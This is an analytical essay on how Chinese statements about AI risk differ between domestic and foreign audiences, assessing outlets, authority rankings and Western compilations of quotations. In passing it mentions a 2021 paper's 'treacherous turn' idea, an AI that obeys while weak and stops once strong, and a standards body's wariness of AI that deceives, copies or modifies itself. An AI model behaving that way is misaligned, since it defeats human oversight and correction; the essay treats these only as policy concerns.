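# What China Says About AI Risk at Home and Abroad

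## Who publishes what, and for whom

Chinese officials, military officers and scientists have spoken often about the dangers of artificial intelligence. International-facing texts, such as a speech at the United Nations, a summit address or a foreign ministry initiative, are mainly for foreigners. Domestic-facing texts, usually in Chinese only, are for officials, soldiers, specialists or the public inside China. A few texts serve both audiences. For example, a speech at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC), which Shanghai hosts every July, becomes a dual-audience text when Chinese newspapers reprint it.

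Foreigners who want to know how seriously Beijing takes AI risk have to work from these texts, because the Communist Party does not publish its deliberations. Even a readout, the official summary of a meeting or speech, may leave out much of what people said. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, collects Chinese statements as signs that China wants to coordinate. It is an engagement-oriented report, one that argues, or that others use to argue, that China shares enough concern to be worth working with. It cites the warning that Xi Jinping, China's president and the Party's general secretary, gave at WAIC in July 2026 about loss of control, which means an AI system acting outside human control in a way people cannot readily stop or reverse. How much such a quotation can prove depends on who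 issued it, in which outlet and for which readers.

### The outlets and their owners

The Party's Central Propaganda Department oversees nearly all Chinese publishing. It tells editors how to frame the news and which subjects to leave out, and since 1998 it has called itself the "Publicity" Department in English. *Black and White and Red All Over* (Bachman 2020), a study for the American research organization CNA, describes how the department also oversees the foreign side of this work. The State Council Information Office, which issues government white papers and manages foreign reporters, is called the Office of External Propaganda inside the Party, though it looks like a cabinet body. This arrangement is known in Chinese as "one structure, two nameplates." Since 2005 the office's head has also been a deputy director of the Propaganda Department.

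| Outlet | Who controls it | Main readers |
|---|---|---|
| *Qiushi* ("Seeking Truth") | The Party's Central Committee, as its own periodical | Party officials and theorists |
| *People's Daily* | The Central Committee, through the Propaganda Department | Party members and officials; an Overseas Edition for Chinese abroad |
| *PLA Daily* | The Central Military Commission, the top military command | Soldiers and officers; China Military Online carries an English version |
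| Xinhua | The State Council, China's cabinet | Chinese newsrooms and the public; foreign-language services for readers abroad |
| *China Daily* | The Party's propaganda system | Foreigners, in English |
| Foreign ministry's English site | The Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Diplomats, journalists and researchers abroad |

*China Daily* dates from 1981. Its founders modeled it on Western newspapers to carry official views to foreigners, and it also buys space in prestigious foreign papers for a supplement called "China Watch." The foreign ministry posts English versions of speeches, position papers and press conferences on its website. The military serves domestic and foreign readers through one organization. In 2018 the People's Liberation Army (PLA) put *PLA Daily* and its websites into a single News Media Center, and Bachman found that one man edited both the defense ministry's website and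 China Military Online.

When a Chinese text and an English one differ, the reason may be separate authorship but is rarely separate ownership. Ministries write their own texts and have their own interests, and differences between the foreign ministry's texts and the science ministry's can come from rivalry or simply from a division of labor.

### Inside and outside

The Party calls its practice of writing differently for readers at home and abroad *neiwai youbie* (内外有别), or "distinction between inside and outside." It became the working principle after 1949, according to *External Propaganda*, Lyhne-Gold's entry in the dictionary of the China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media. Its premise is that audiences in China and abroad are fundamentally different, so publicity for foreigners has to fit their cultures, habits and languages. In a 1990 circular, the Central Committee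 asked for closer study of particular countries and for channels that would reach foreign elites. Under Xi the slogan has been to "tell China's story well," and in a 2013 speech to propaganda officials he asked for concepts that people both at home and abroad could understand.

None of this is an instruction to lie, since tailoring a message can mean choosing different examples or leaving out jargon. But it can go further. Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Hearing on “China's Narratives Regarding National Security Policy”* (2011), testimony to a US commission, describes two cases. After China destroyed a satellite in a January 2007 weapons test, its authorities blamed their silence on poor coordination between ministries, but gave that explanation only in channels for foreigners. In January 2011, a new Chinese stealth fighter made its first test flight while the US defense secretary, Robert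 Gates, was in Beijing. Hu Jintao, then China's leader, claimed not to have known about it. Domestic media left out his claim, apart from one web portal, which found it hard to believe.

Those episodes show that officials can keep a line out of the domestic press when it would embarrass them there. But they concern two awkward military surprises, and the testimony's cases were chosen to support a warning to American planners. The testimony also reports that new and assertive territorial claims tended to appear in foreign-directed channels before domestic ones, so the outward version is not always the gentler one. More systematic evidence is scarce. Tong (Adam) Wu, at the University of California, San Diego, compared state media posts about the 2019 Hong Kong protests on Weibo, which Chinese readers use, and on Twitter, which China blocks, and found that the content differed significantly.

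The two streams were easy to keep apart when domestic radio reached only domestic listeners, but the internet made this hard. By the 2000s some Chinese scholars argued that the distinction had lost its meaning, though the Great Firewall, the state's system for blocking foreign websites, preserved much of it in practice. A *People's Daily* commentary that Lyhne-Gold quotes says the distinction will continue to guide foreign communication, but concedes that the internet has challenged it.

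Newsletters and think tanks now routinely translate *People's Daily*, and domestic texts reach foreign readers within hours. The paper's editors know this and sometimes write with those readers in mind. Through 2025, articles signed Zhong Sheng, a pen name the paper uses for foreign affairs, attacked American tariffs by quoting American critics and citing American economic history. Lowy Institute's *Behind Zhong Sheng Pseudonym* concludes that the articles were aimed partly at the debate in the United States.

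Western writing on AI risk also reaches Chinese readers. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay on the risks of advanced AI. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) recounts that a popular WeChat account called AI Era gave readers in mainland China a faithful summary the next day. *People's Daily* also promotes Xi's global initiatives to its own readers, which the China Media Project sees as a way to signal legitimacy inside the Party. On August 17, 2026, the paper's front page set two columns on AI side by side like a traditional couplet, one about the country and one about the world. The China Media Project interpreted the pair as a claim to legitimacy both at home and abroad. An official who drafts a UN speech on AI therefore has to expect Chinese readers, and an editor at *People's Daily* has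 to expect foreign ones. With both audiences reading, a difference in emphasis would be much easier to keep up than two contradictory stories.

### Which texts carry authority

A text's intended audience does not determine its authority. An authoritative text states the position of the Party or government, while a signed article states its author's view. A foreign ministry statement written entirely for foreigners can be fully authoritative, while a professor's column in a Party newspaper can be written only for Chinese readers and bind nobody.

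The standard method for telling them apart comes from the study of Chinese war threats. *China's Forbearance Has Limits* (Godwin and Miller 2013) ranks leaders' statements by the speaker's office, from the general secretary down through the Politburo (the Party's leadership body of about two dozen people) and ministers to provincial chiefs. For the foreign ministry, a comment at a press briefing ranks lowest, followed by a spokesman's statement and then a statement in the ministry's own name. A statement by the government ranks above all three. In *People's Daily*, only articles that represent the paper as an institution count, chiefly editorials and, a step lower, "commentator articles"; reporting and signed articles do not. Commentary in *PLA Daily* is a step or more less authoritative, and Xinhua's own commentary counts only when the agency marks it as "authorized."

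The method has a record behind it. In 1978 *People's Daily* printed its first authoritative comment on the border dispute with Vietnam on September 4, moved up to an editorial on November 10, and on December 25 ran another under the title "Our Forbearance Is Limited." Chinese troops attacked on February 17, 1979. AI policy is a different kind of subject, with no adversary to deter and no deadline, so the ladder is a better guide to who is speaking than to what Beijing will do next. For texts on AI the order runs roughly like this:

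1. Decisions of the Central Committee, which set policy.
2. Speeches by Xi, then by other leaders according to rank.
3. Editorials and commentator articles in *People's Daily*.
4. Commentaries under an institutional pen name.
5. Essays by serving ministers.
6. Signed articles by scholars, scientists, officers and retired officials.

The middle of the list is uncertain, mainly because of pen names. In June 2022 *People's Daily* carried a commentary by "Zhong Zuwen," a pen name that puns on the Chinese for "article of the Central Organization Department," the Party's personnel office (China Media Project, *Pen Names for Power Struggles*, 2022). *Secret Codes of Political Propaganda* (Tsai and Kao, 2013) identifies more than 20 writing teams that use such names. "Ren Zhongping" stands for important commentary by *People's Daily* itself, "Guo Jiping" for its international department and "Qiu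 Shi" for the editors of *Qiushi*. One former propaganda official described six stages of drafting and approval before publication, so these articles are carefully prepared, but each still gives the view of one unit. Tsai and Kao report, citing a scholar at a government think tank, that Hu Jintao set up a team in 2010 to attack his own premier's calls for political reform.

Experts also disagree about the "special commentator" byline in *People's Daily*. Godwin and Miller treat it as only quasi-authoritative, whereas Tsai and Kao place it above ordinary commentator articles because the office behind it may outrank the Propaganda Department. A serving minister's essay is also hard to rank. Godwin and Miller put a minister's statement about level with a quasi-authoritative article, but the essay is a signed piece, and the minister may be using it to argue for the ministry's share of a policy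 that others have yet to settle.

Foreign readers most easily misread sources on the bottom rung. On March 11, 2026, *People's Daily* gave much of its theory page to an article on AI by Miao Wei, a former minister of industry and information technology who now sits on the standing committee of a national advisory body. The newsletter Tracking People's Daily translates it at length in *Miao Wei Outlines China's Vision for AI Development & Governance* (2026). Miao warns that AI is increasingly likely to cause major security problems and "even systemic risks." A hurried reader could quote that line as the Party's official view because it appeared in the Party's official newspaper.

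Miao spends much of the article asking for changes, not reporting government decisions. Miao argues that China must overhaul how it finances AI, because the national AI investment fund holds about 60 billion yuan, while four American companies planned some $650 billion in capital spending for 2026. Miao also says regulators should build "sandboxes" that exempt new products from some current rules. The article's quotations from Xi, including one on coordinating development and security, carry the authority of the speeches they come from, but the rest carries only Miao's own. Miao's views are still useful evidence, since the editors are unlikely to have printed a view that the leadership had ruled out, and the newsletter's writer reasonably calls the article a significant perspective among China's elite.

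A writer's fame, like a publication's name, can mislead readers about how official a view is. Many readers have suspected that posts by Hu Xijin, former editor of the nationalist tabloid *Global Times*, carry far more official weight than other voices in the mainland media. *Providing "Chicken Soup for the Soul"*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, discusses this suspicion in explaining how the missions of different branches of the official media differ.

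### Safety, security and *anquan*

Even a text of the highest rank can be hard to interpret, because Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security." The word can refer to preventing explosions at a chemical plant, keeping hackers out of a network or protecting a political system from challenge. A translator into English must choose between the two words, and the choice can change what a sentence appears to be about.

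The best-known case is a clause in the decision of the Third Plenum, a meeting of the Central Committee in July 2024. The Party's official English version calls on the country to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence." *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan 2024) translates the clause more literally as "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system." The word translated as "safety," *anquan*, can also mean "security," in which case the clause could be about hacking, leaked data or forbidden content. *Anquan* does not specifically mean keeping very powerful systems under human control, which is what "AI safety" suggests to a Western reader.

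Readers therefore have to infer the clause's meaning from its context. Sheehan points out that it appears in a passage on public security, after food and drug safety, disaster relief and biosafety, while the decision deals with AI-generated content elsewhere. That makes large-scale danger to the public the likelier meaning. But the clause also comes directly after a call for stronger cybersecurity, which leaves some room for the other reading. The follow-up texts did not settle the matter. An official explainer covered jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations. An op-ed in *People's Daily* called for "frontier safety technology" for large models, which is much closer to Western concerns. The explainer should count for more because it ranks higher in authority, but it is vaguer about extreme risks.

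The ambiguity of *anquan* matters in regulation. China's early rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes required companies to carry out *anquan* evaluations. These were meant to stop politically sensitive content and content that infringed citizens' economic or social rights, though an English reader may take "safety evaluation" to mean a test for dangerous capabilities. Leaders' stock phrases need equally careful reading. Party writers use fixed formulas, *tifa* (提法), which follow their own rules, and RAND, the American research organization, has published an introduction to them for analysts. One contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* on Xi's 2026 WAIC speech notes that a familiar term in the speech may refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology, and finds the explicit phrase "loss of control" (失控) more interesting because it was new.

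### Three hypotheses

Three accounts could explain how the outward and inward texts fit together.

The same-story hypothesis holds that Chinese officials tell domestic and foreign audiences much the same thing. If so, high-level domestic documents should name the risks that diplomats name abroad, in a similar order, and domestic rules should address those risks. The wording should also reach Chinese readers at least as early as foreign ones. In 2021, an expert committee under the science ministry wrote that AI should always remain under human control, two years before Xi put nearly the same words into the Global AI Governance Initiative. This precedent is promising, but Sheehan cautions that the committee's document was soft law from a single ministry.

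Skeptics suspect that China's talk of AI risk is mainly for foreigners. If they are right, warnings of catastrophe should cluster in summit speeches and English-language initiatives, and should appear at home only in low-ranking articles or in reports of what leaders told visitors. China would have a motive, since signing the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of advanced AI at a British summit in 2023 also secured it a seat in talks from which it feared exclusion. Jamestown Foundation's *Party Messaging Belies International Outreach* makes the general case for trusting the domestic version. The Party expects its more than 100 million members to absorb what *People's Daily* prints, which makes the newspaper's content "in some ways more true" than anything the Party tells outsiders. This is a good reason to read *People's Daily* but a weaker reason to treat it as evidence of private belief,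 since the Party is trying to persuade its members too. The Third Plenum clause is evidence against the skeptics' view if *anquan* there means what Sheehan thinks it means.

The ranking hypothesis, which lies between these, holds that the same risks appear in both sets of texts but in a different order of importance and with different policies attached. Texts for foreign audiences should put loss of control and misuse near the top, with UN-led cooperation as the remedy. Domestic texts should put political stability, control of information and dependence on American technology first, with content rules, technical standards and Chinese-made chips as the remedies. In *Chinese Assessments of AI*, Arcesati and Creemers found something like this in four domestic texts selected by American translators. Creemers concludes that managing risk is a first priority, particularly where undesirable content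 or national security issues threaten "regime integrity," but that AI is also critical to China's growth model. Four texts are a small sample for a claim about a whole state, and one of them is the readout of a cabinet meeting on rural revitalization.

Finding the words "loss of control" in an authoritative Chinese text would seriously weaken the skeptics' hypothesis, but distinguishing between the other two also requires looking at which dangers the text lists above it and what officials then require companies, laboratories or army units to do. Silence at home is harder to interpret, because it may mean that nobody in power is worried or that the Propaganda Department has judged the subject too alarming for the public.

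## Two reports built from quotations

Western arguments for working with China on AI risk often rest on lists of quotations. Two such lists are MIRI's memo and *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin 2024), by a Georgetown University researcher and an independent co-author. Wasil and Durgin set Chinese statements beside American ones. MIRI quotes mostly what Chinese speakers have told foreigners. Wasil and Durgin take most of their quotations about danger from texts for Chinese readers, but nearly all of their quotations about cooperation come from a single foreign ministry initiative.

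### The notes in MIRI's memo

MIRI does not explain how it searched for its quotations. The July 2026 version has 18 notes. In the table below, a recording or translation counts as the original statement. News reports, foreign analyses and documents that originated abroad count as Western and third-party.

| Kind of text | Count | Note numbers | What MIRI cites |
|---|---|---|---|
| International-facing | 8 | 3, 5, 7, 8, 10, 13, 17, 18 | A vice premier at Davos; two speakers at the UN Security Council; two foreign ministry texts; the website of China's AI safety institute; a panel with a US senator; a scholar's essay on US–China trust |
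| Domestic-facing | 1 | 1 | The 2017 national plan for developing AI |
| Dual-audience | 1 | 2 | Xi's speech at WAIC in July 2026 |
| Western and third-party | 8 | 4, 6, 9, 11, 12, 14, 15, 16 | Three news reports; the Bletchley Declaration; an American think tank's analysis; two open letters; an English-language page about one scientist |

Some of these placements are debatable. The panel was an American event, hosted by Senator Bernie Sanders in April 2026, but it later reached Chinese readers through a commentary that several Chinese sites carried, according to AI Frontiers. The safety institute's website presumably has Chinese readers too. But moving these notes to another row would add nothing to the domestic one.

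The only domestic text MIRI cites is the 2017 plan. It quotes nothing from the plan and uses it only to support its opening claim, that China has signaled a willingness to engage on global governance since at least that year. *Qiushi*, *People's Daily* and *PLA Daily* do not appear in any note. The closest source is the English edition of *Global Times*, which printed a 2023 address to the Security Council by Yi Zeng, an AI ethics researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

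Tracing the third-party notes to their original speakers changes the count only slightly. Xi made the remark about nuclear weapons to Joe Biden, and Li Qiang, the premier, spoke at WAIC in 2025. The Bletchley Declaration came out of a British summit, and American nonprofits wrote the two open letters, which Yi Zeng signed. The think tank's analysis is cited to show who leads the safety institute. The remaining two are a warning by the computer scientist Andrew Yao, which MIRI takes from a Hong Kong newspaper, and an interview with Yi Zeng. If both first appeared in Chinese for Chinese readers, the domestic total would be three out of 18.

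The speakers also differ in rank, and the lower-ranking ones use the strongest language. The officials quoted in MIRI's memo talk about keeping AI under human control. The words "extinction" and "existential risks" come only from scholars, who with their institute account for half of the notes. Yi Zeng appears in six of them. An inattentive reader could conclude that the Chinese government has warned of human extinction, but the memo contains no such statement from the government.

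MIRI has revised the memo over the year. The April version had 17 notes, one of which cited an article in *The Economist* about the Third Plenum's call for AI safety oversight. By July MIRI had dropped that note, which was the memo's only reference to a Central Committee decision. The evidence was second-hand and depended on one reading of *anquan*, so the loss was limited, but nothing else in the memo ranked as high. In October MIRI added a September 2026 framework from TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee. TC260 issues the framework in Chinese and English, so two of the memo's 19 texts are now dual-audience. MIRI also removed its own gloss that Xi had "warned that AI could escape human control" and now presents Xi's words about forestalling loss of control without comment.

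The memo is weak evidence for choosing among the three hypotheses, because the skeptics would expect to find a list of warnings to foreigners. Xi's speech is stronger evidence than the rest because it was also released in China.

### How the words reached English

Several of MIRI's English quotations are translated from Chinese. Xi's speech is the easiest to trace. Xinhua published the official English version as Xi's *Full text* (2026), and the foreign ministry released the Chinese version the same day. A bilingual edition, Xi's *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), prints that Chinese text beside a separate English translation. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026), heads of state and of international organizations attended, so Xi was addressing foreigners with a text that any Chinese reader could look up.

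The wording of the Davos quotation varies more between sources. MIRI quotes Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier, as warning in January 2025 against "reckless competition" among countries, a wording it takes from a C-SPAN video. The official summary, in the Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai's *Ding Xuexiang on Enabling AI and Other Scientific and Technological Innovation* (2025), has "disorderly competition," and the newsletter Geopolitechs has "uncontrolled competition." "Reckless" implies taking risks with safety, whereas "disorderly" may mean only that there are no agreed rules, so the adjective is weak evidence that Beijing fears an unsafe race.

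MIRI's note also calls the remark part of a speech, but *Chinese vice premier calls for responsible AI global governance* (Cao 2025), a *China Daily* report, says that Ding was answering questions from Klaus Schwab, the forum's founder. An answer on stage may be less carefully prepared than a speech, although officials of Ding's rank rarely improvise on such subjects.

Even the name of the safety institute changes in translation. In English it is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), but the Chinese name given by the Carnegie Endowment (2025), 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, literally means "China AI Development and Safety Research Network," with development before safety. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*, its founders launched it at the French AI summit in February 2025 and presented it as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. An English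 name that put safety first suited that occasion. One name proves little about priorities, but readers who see only English quotations would miss this kind of difference.

### Wasil and Durgin's Chinese search

Durgin, who reads Chinese fluently, began by searching for 通用人工智能, the usual term for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle a broad range of intellectual work. The results supplied further search terms, such as 生存风险 ("existential risk") and 对齐 ("alignment," the problem of making an AI system's goals match human ones). Wasil and Durgin gave priority to officials and to senior academics who advise them. They used existing translations where available, and Durgin translated the rest.

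They then focused on statements that acknowledged extreme risks or threats to safety and security, a rule that matters more than the keywords. They did not try to describe the debate over how likely or plausible such risks are. The result is 12 Chinese quotations from seven sources.

| Source | On safety | On cooperation | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TC260's requirements for generative AI services, 2024 | 3 | 0 | Domestic |
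| Paper from Peking University, 2021 | 1 | 0 | Domestic |
| Ya-Qin Zhang in a Chinese magazine, 2023 | 1 | 0 | Domestic |
| Fang Binxing's work on AI safety and security, 2020 | 1 | 0 | Domestic |
| Yi Zeng, 2023 | 1 | 0 | Original outlet not named |
| Zhang Bo, 2022 | 0 | 1 | Original outlet not named |
| Foreign ministry's Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 | 0 | 4 | International |
| **Total** | **7** | **5** | |

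Six of the seven safety quotations therefore come from texts for Chinese readers, while none of the quotations in MIRI's July memo whose first audience can be traced do. This makes the safety half much better evidence than the memo that people inside China discuss the danger among themselves. The cooperation half is aimed at foreign audiences as much as the memo is. The fears about AGI come from scientists and a standards committee, and most of the calls for a UN institution to govern it come from diplomats. Read together, the two halves wrongly suggest that a single speaker, China, wants the institution because it fears AGI.

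In the safety half, two of the three TC260 passages are about forbidden speech, such as content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, and not about AGI. The document's title also contains *anquan*, which can mean either "safety" or "security." Wasil and Durgin call the document "Basic Security Requirements," while the translation from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology is titled *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260, 2024). Wasil and Durgin do point out that concern with illegal content sets the Chinese discussion apart from the American one.

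In the third passage, a regulator asks companies to be wary of AI that can deceive people, copy itself or modify itself. In AGORA's English text of *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, this request follows a sentence about work that providers must do "on their own," in addition to the document's basic requirements. It is significant that the regulator wrote down this worry, but a company could not learn from the request what test it had to pass.

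### One quotation traced to its source

*Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues 2021) contains the most dramatic line in the collection, that if an intelligence explosion occurs, "the default result will inevitably be catastrophic." An intelligence explosion is a process in which AI systems improve themselves faster and faster. The paper was first published in Chinese in a journal of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, which also funded the work as part of a project on AI safety and technological self-reliance. This suggests that the warning was not written for the benefit of foreigners.

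Wasil and Durgin attribute the line only to scientists at Peking University, which understates its importance. The seven co-authors include Huang Tiejun, who has led the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed laboratory, and Gao Wen, whose paper and lectures Sheehan treats as an early sign of concern among influential scientists.

In other ways, quoting the sentence alone oversells the paper. Liu and colleagues recommend that humanity "design a controlled intelligence explosion" with the right starting conditions, so they were not arguing against building such a system. They take much of their framework from *Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, including the idea of a "treacherous turn," in which an AI system obeys while it is weak but stops once it is strong. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a newsletter essay based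 mostly on Chinese-language sources, describes the paper as meandering and perhaps conceptually confused. For example, the paper proposes evolutionary algorithms as a feasible way to give AI human values, then calls the approach extremely difficult a paragraph later.

The 2021 paper that supplied the collection's most alarming quotation also supports the view that few people in China shared the alarm. In a sentence that neither compilation would have had a reason to print, Liu and colleagues complain in their introduction that Chinese academics and companies concentrate on developing AI and rarely pay attention to the value of AGI safety.

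Liu and colleagues could also have filled a gap in the cooperation half. They devote a section to international cooperation on AGI, which they recommend to China. But they mainly want shared research, partly to cope with emergencies and partly to get AGI into use. This is quite different from the foreign ministry's proposal for an international institution.

Many of the quotations reached English through Concordia AI, a Beijing organization that works on AI safety. Wasil and Durgin cite four of their 12 quotations through its website, and its founder helped to translate the 2021 paper. MIRI cites an interview with Yi Zeng through the same website, so both compilations include Zeng's comparison of how a superintelligence might see humans with how humans see ants. The wording differs slightly, and neither compilation names a Chinese original. They also share a sentence from the Global AI Governance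 Initiative and one from the Bletchley Declaration, and a quotation that appears in both counts as only one piece of evidence.

### What a list of quotations can prove

A genuine quotation proves that somebody said something, and sometimes that is enough. At a congressional hearing in 2025, Thomas Mahnken, of the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, an American defense think tank, said he suspected that "no parallel conversation" about AI risk was going on in China. Logogram quotes the remark to rebut it, and a few speeches to Chinese audiences on Chinese platforms are enough to do so. Wasil and Durgin's domestic sources also rebut it. MIRI's notes are weaker evidence against it, because speeches in New York or Davos don't show that a conversation is happening in China.

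Lists like these cannot show how common a view is. Suppose that Chinese officials and scientists make 1,000 public statements about AI in a year, and that a search for "existential risk" and similar terms finds 50. In 20 of those, the speaker takes the danger seriously, and in the other 30 the speaker dismisses it or mentions it in passing. A compiler who wants only acknowledgments of the danger picks the best 12 of the 20.

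All 12 quotations are real, and all 12 express concern. So do 20 of the 50 search results, or 40 percent, but only 20 of all 1,000 statements, or 2 percent, assuming the search missed nothing. If 400 of the 1,000 speakers had expressed concern, the compiler could have published the same 12 quotations. The list shows that China has at least 12 such statements, but readers can't tell from it whether the worry is rare or widespread. They probably could from a random sample of 50 statements, which would contain about one expression of concern if 20 of the 1,000 speakers were concerned and about 20 if 400 were.

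The same problem affects comparisons between countries. Wasil and Durgin print 12 Chinese quotations and seven American ones, but this doesn't show that China is more worried. The counts also don't reflect how much weight each quotation deserves. A line from Xi gets one bullet point, as does a line from a professor or from somebody with a commercial interest in the subject. Logogram mentions that Zhang Bo, whom Wasil and Durgin quote on cooperation, is also chief scientist at RealAI, which sells AI security products.

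Wasil and Durgin anticipate most of this. They call their approach "semi-structured and not meant to be systematic or comprehensive," and their method subjective. They say that they studied one part of the discussion among one group of people, had no access to what policymakers say in private, and expect that views may change quickly. They aimed to offer illustrations, and they suggest that later researchers take a quantitative approach. This is a fair reply to the complaint that the paper is not a survey, but it is less of a defense for their conclusion that "major technical officials and policymakers in both countries" have acknowledged extreme risks. On the Chinese side, the acknowledgment from policymakers consists of one passage in a technical document and China's signature on the Bletchley Declaration.

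An AI Frontiers study of how Chinese media covered Western writing on AI safety shows what counting adds to quotation. Its writer, Calvin Duff, a British diplomat on sabbatical, collected 61 mainland Chinese sources that discussed at least one of four Western essays on advanced AI. Duff found that 85 percent of the sources took no position on the essays' arguments. Only 43 percent mentioned competition between the United States and China, although it is a central theme of all four essays. Someone collecting striking quotations would have missed that omission, because there was nothing to quote. Duff's percentages are also limited, because the sample leaves out every Chinese outlet that ignored the essays.

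## Reports built from domestic documents

Researchers can avoid the weakness of hand-picked quotations by choosing a set of documents first and then recording everything in them that concerns risk. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) did this with 44 policy and company documents, 30 of them Chinese, in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*. They excluded international declarations, such as the Bletchley Declaration that MIRI cites, because they wanted to see how each country presents its priorities to a domestic audience.

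Papers from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, combine domestic and international texts, while reports from Beijing-based Concordia AI put them in separate chapters. This work as a whole suggests that Chinese officials regulate AI more closely than their summit speeches imply, and that they write much less about losing control of it in domestic documents than in international ones.

### A corpus without summit declarations

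Siddiqui and seven co-authors collected their documents in April 2024 and finished the analysis in June. They kept to national-level texts, mostly from 2023 or later, and excluded provincial policies, court decisions and think-tank reports. They made an exception for two draft AI laws by Chinese scholars, which might influence national policy. The government documents came from the Digital Policy Alert database and Concordia's 2023 report.

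| Issuer | Chinese documents | Chinese quotations | American documents | American quotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 13 | 115 | 3 | 22 |
| Communist Party | 3 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Government | 11 | 57 | 9 | 161 |
| Legislature | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Others | 3 | 44 | 1 | 4 |
| **Total** | **30** | **241** | **14** | **189** |

Companies supplied nearly half of the Chinese quotations, and the Party and government together supplied about a third. Of the American quotations, 85 percent came from the executive branch, many from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The study therefore often compares Chinese companies with the American government. For example, on robustness, meaning whether a system still works under unusual conditions, the Chinese evidence is two white papers, one from Alibaba and one from an industry group, while the American evidence is a framework from the federal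 standards agency.

Siddiqui and colleagues included companies because they sit on China's standards committees and their white papers show how they apply the rules. But a company such as Alibaba can't state the Party's position, and not all the companies wrote for readers in China. The technical papers on two Chinese language models, GLM-130B and Baichuan 2, are in English and address AI researchers everywhere.

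The team read each document line by line and tagged relevant passages using a list of risks and policies adapted from AGORA, a Georgetown University archive of AI rules. They rated the overlap between the two countries strong if most or all of the material agreed, moderate if it partly agreed but differed in important ways, and weak if most of it pointed to different understandings. Two authors graded each item separately and settled disagreements by discussion. The team did not calculate inter-coder statistics, which measure how often people working separately give a passage the same tag. Another team might therefore have tagged the documents quite differently, which would affect the loosely defined "moderate" grade most.

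Licensing and registration, for example, received a moderate grade. Biden's order required developers to notify the government about general models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a rough measure of how powerful a model is. Chinese rules require a filing for services that could mobilize the public. Both governments kept a register, but China's is based on political reach rather than capability. A company with a weak but popular chatbot would have to file in China but not in the United States.

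Agreement was strong only on uncontroversial subjects. Among the eight risks, these were poor reliability and too little transparency for users. Among policies, both countries favored consulting outside experts and companies, and both expected AI itself to help with safety work such as spotting cyberattacks. Agreement was weak on privacy and moderate on the other five risks, which included bias, weak cybersecurity and "dangerous capabilities."

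The dangerous capabilities category matters most for extreme risks, and its single grade covers very different findings. On chemical and biological weapons, Siddiqui and colleagues found quite strong overlap, though American documents mentioned them more often. TC260 mentioned such weapons in a 2024 safety document but removed the mention from a later draft. CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, tested models for advice on hazardous chemicals as one of more than 20 items, and grouped it with gambling and pornography under "content security." The American order instead addressed how much an AI system would add to what a would-be weapon-maker could already find on the internet.

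The team found only "some evidence" of Chinese concern about autonomy, self-replication and escape from human oversight, and far more discussion of these risks in American documents. A reader who saw only the grade could conclude that the two countries were about equally worried about loss of control. The detailed finding counts against the same-story hypothesis, at least for early 2024, because Chinese diplomats had already made human control central to their message abroad.

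The list of risks also limits what the study can show. Its eight risks do not include politically sensitive content, although Siddiqui and colleagues observe that Chinese evaluations concentrate on it. The study can therefore measure how far American worries appear in Chinese documents, but not how they rank beside China's own. Without that ranking, the study cannot distinguish the same-story hypothesis from the ranking hypothesis.

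Both countries have also changed their policies since 2024. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order, the main American document in the comparison, in January 2025. In China, TC260 named loss of control in its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024, five months after the study's document collection ended. In September 2026, Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and biological risks. A new study with the same method might well find more Chinese concern about autonomy.

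### The sources behind Carnegie's claims

In an August 2024 article, Sheehan argued that evidence was mounting that China shared Western fears of extreme risks. By a rough count, the article mentions 17 documents and events. Seven were mainly for people inside China, including the 2021 paper on AGI, the science ministry's ethical norms and the Third Plenum decision. Seven more were international, such as the Bletchley Declaration and two joint statements by Chinese and Western scientists. The other three, at conferences in Beijing and Shanghai, had both domestic and foreign audiences.

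The evidence that scientists are worried starts with the 2021 paper, but most of the rest consists of statements signed with foreign colleagues. The evidence about the leadership starts with diplomacy, namely the Global AI Governance Initiative and Bletchley, which Sheehan treats as inconclusive. The argument that concern has reached the top of the Party therefore depends on the Third Plenum decision and the texts that explained it. This approach is sensible because it gives the most weight to the most authoritative domestic text.

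The explanatory text closest to Western fears, the *People's Daily* op-ed on "frontier safety technology," has little authority. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, a later Carnegie paper by Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), identifies the op-ed's author as a senior official in Jiangsu Province. The op-ed is good evidence that the subject had become acceptable in the Party's newspaper, but weak evidence of what the Central Committee had in mind.

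For their study of the China AI Safety and Development Association, Singer and colleagues conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed hundreds of Chinese-language media reports and Party documents. Their main claims rest on quite different kinds of evidence.

| Claim | Main evidence | Audience of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The association mostly represents China abroad | Its launch in Paris, an op-ed in a Hong Kong newspaper, a website apparently in English only | International |
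| Its leading experts fear catastrophe | A speech at WAIC, joint statements and articles with foreign scientists, a UN briefing | International and dual |
| China's leaders have begun to take the risks seriously | The Third Plenum decision, the readout of a 2025 Politburo study session, an ambassador's speech | Mostly domestic |
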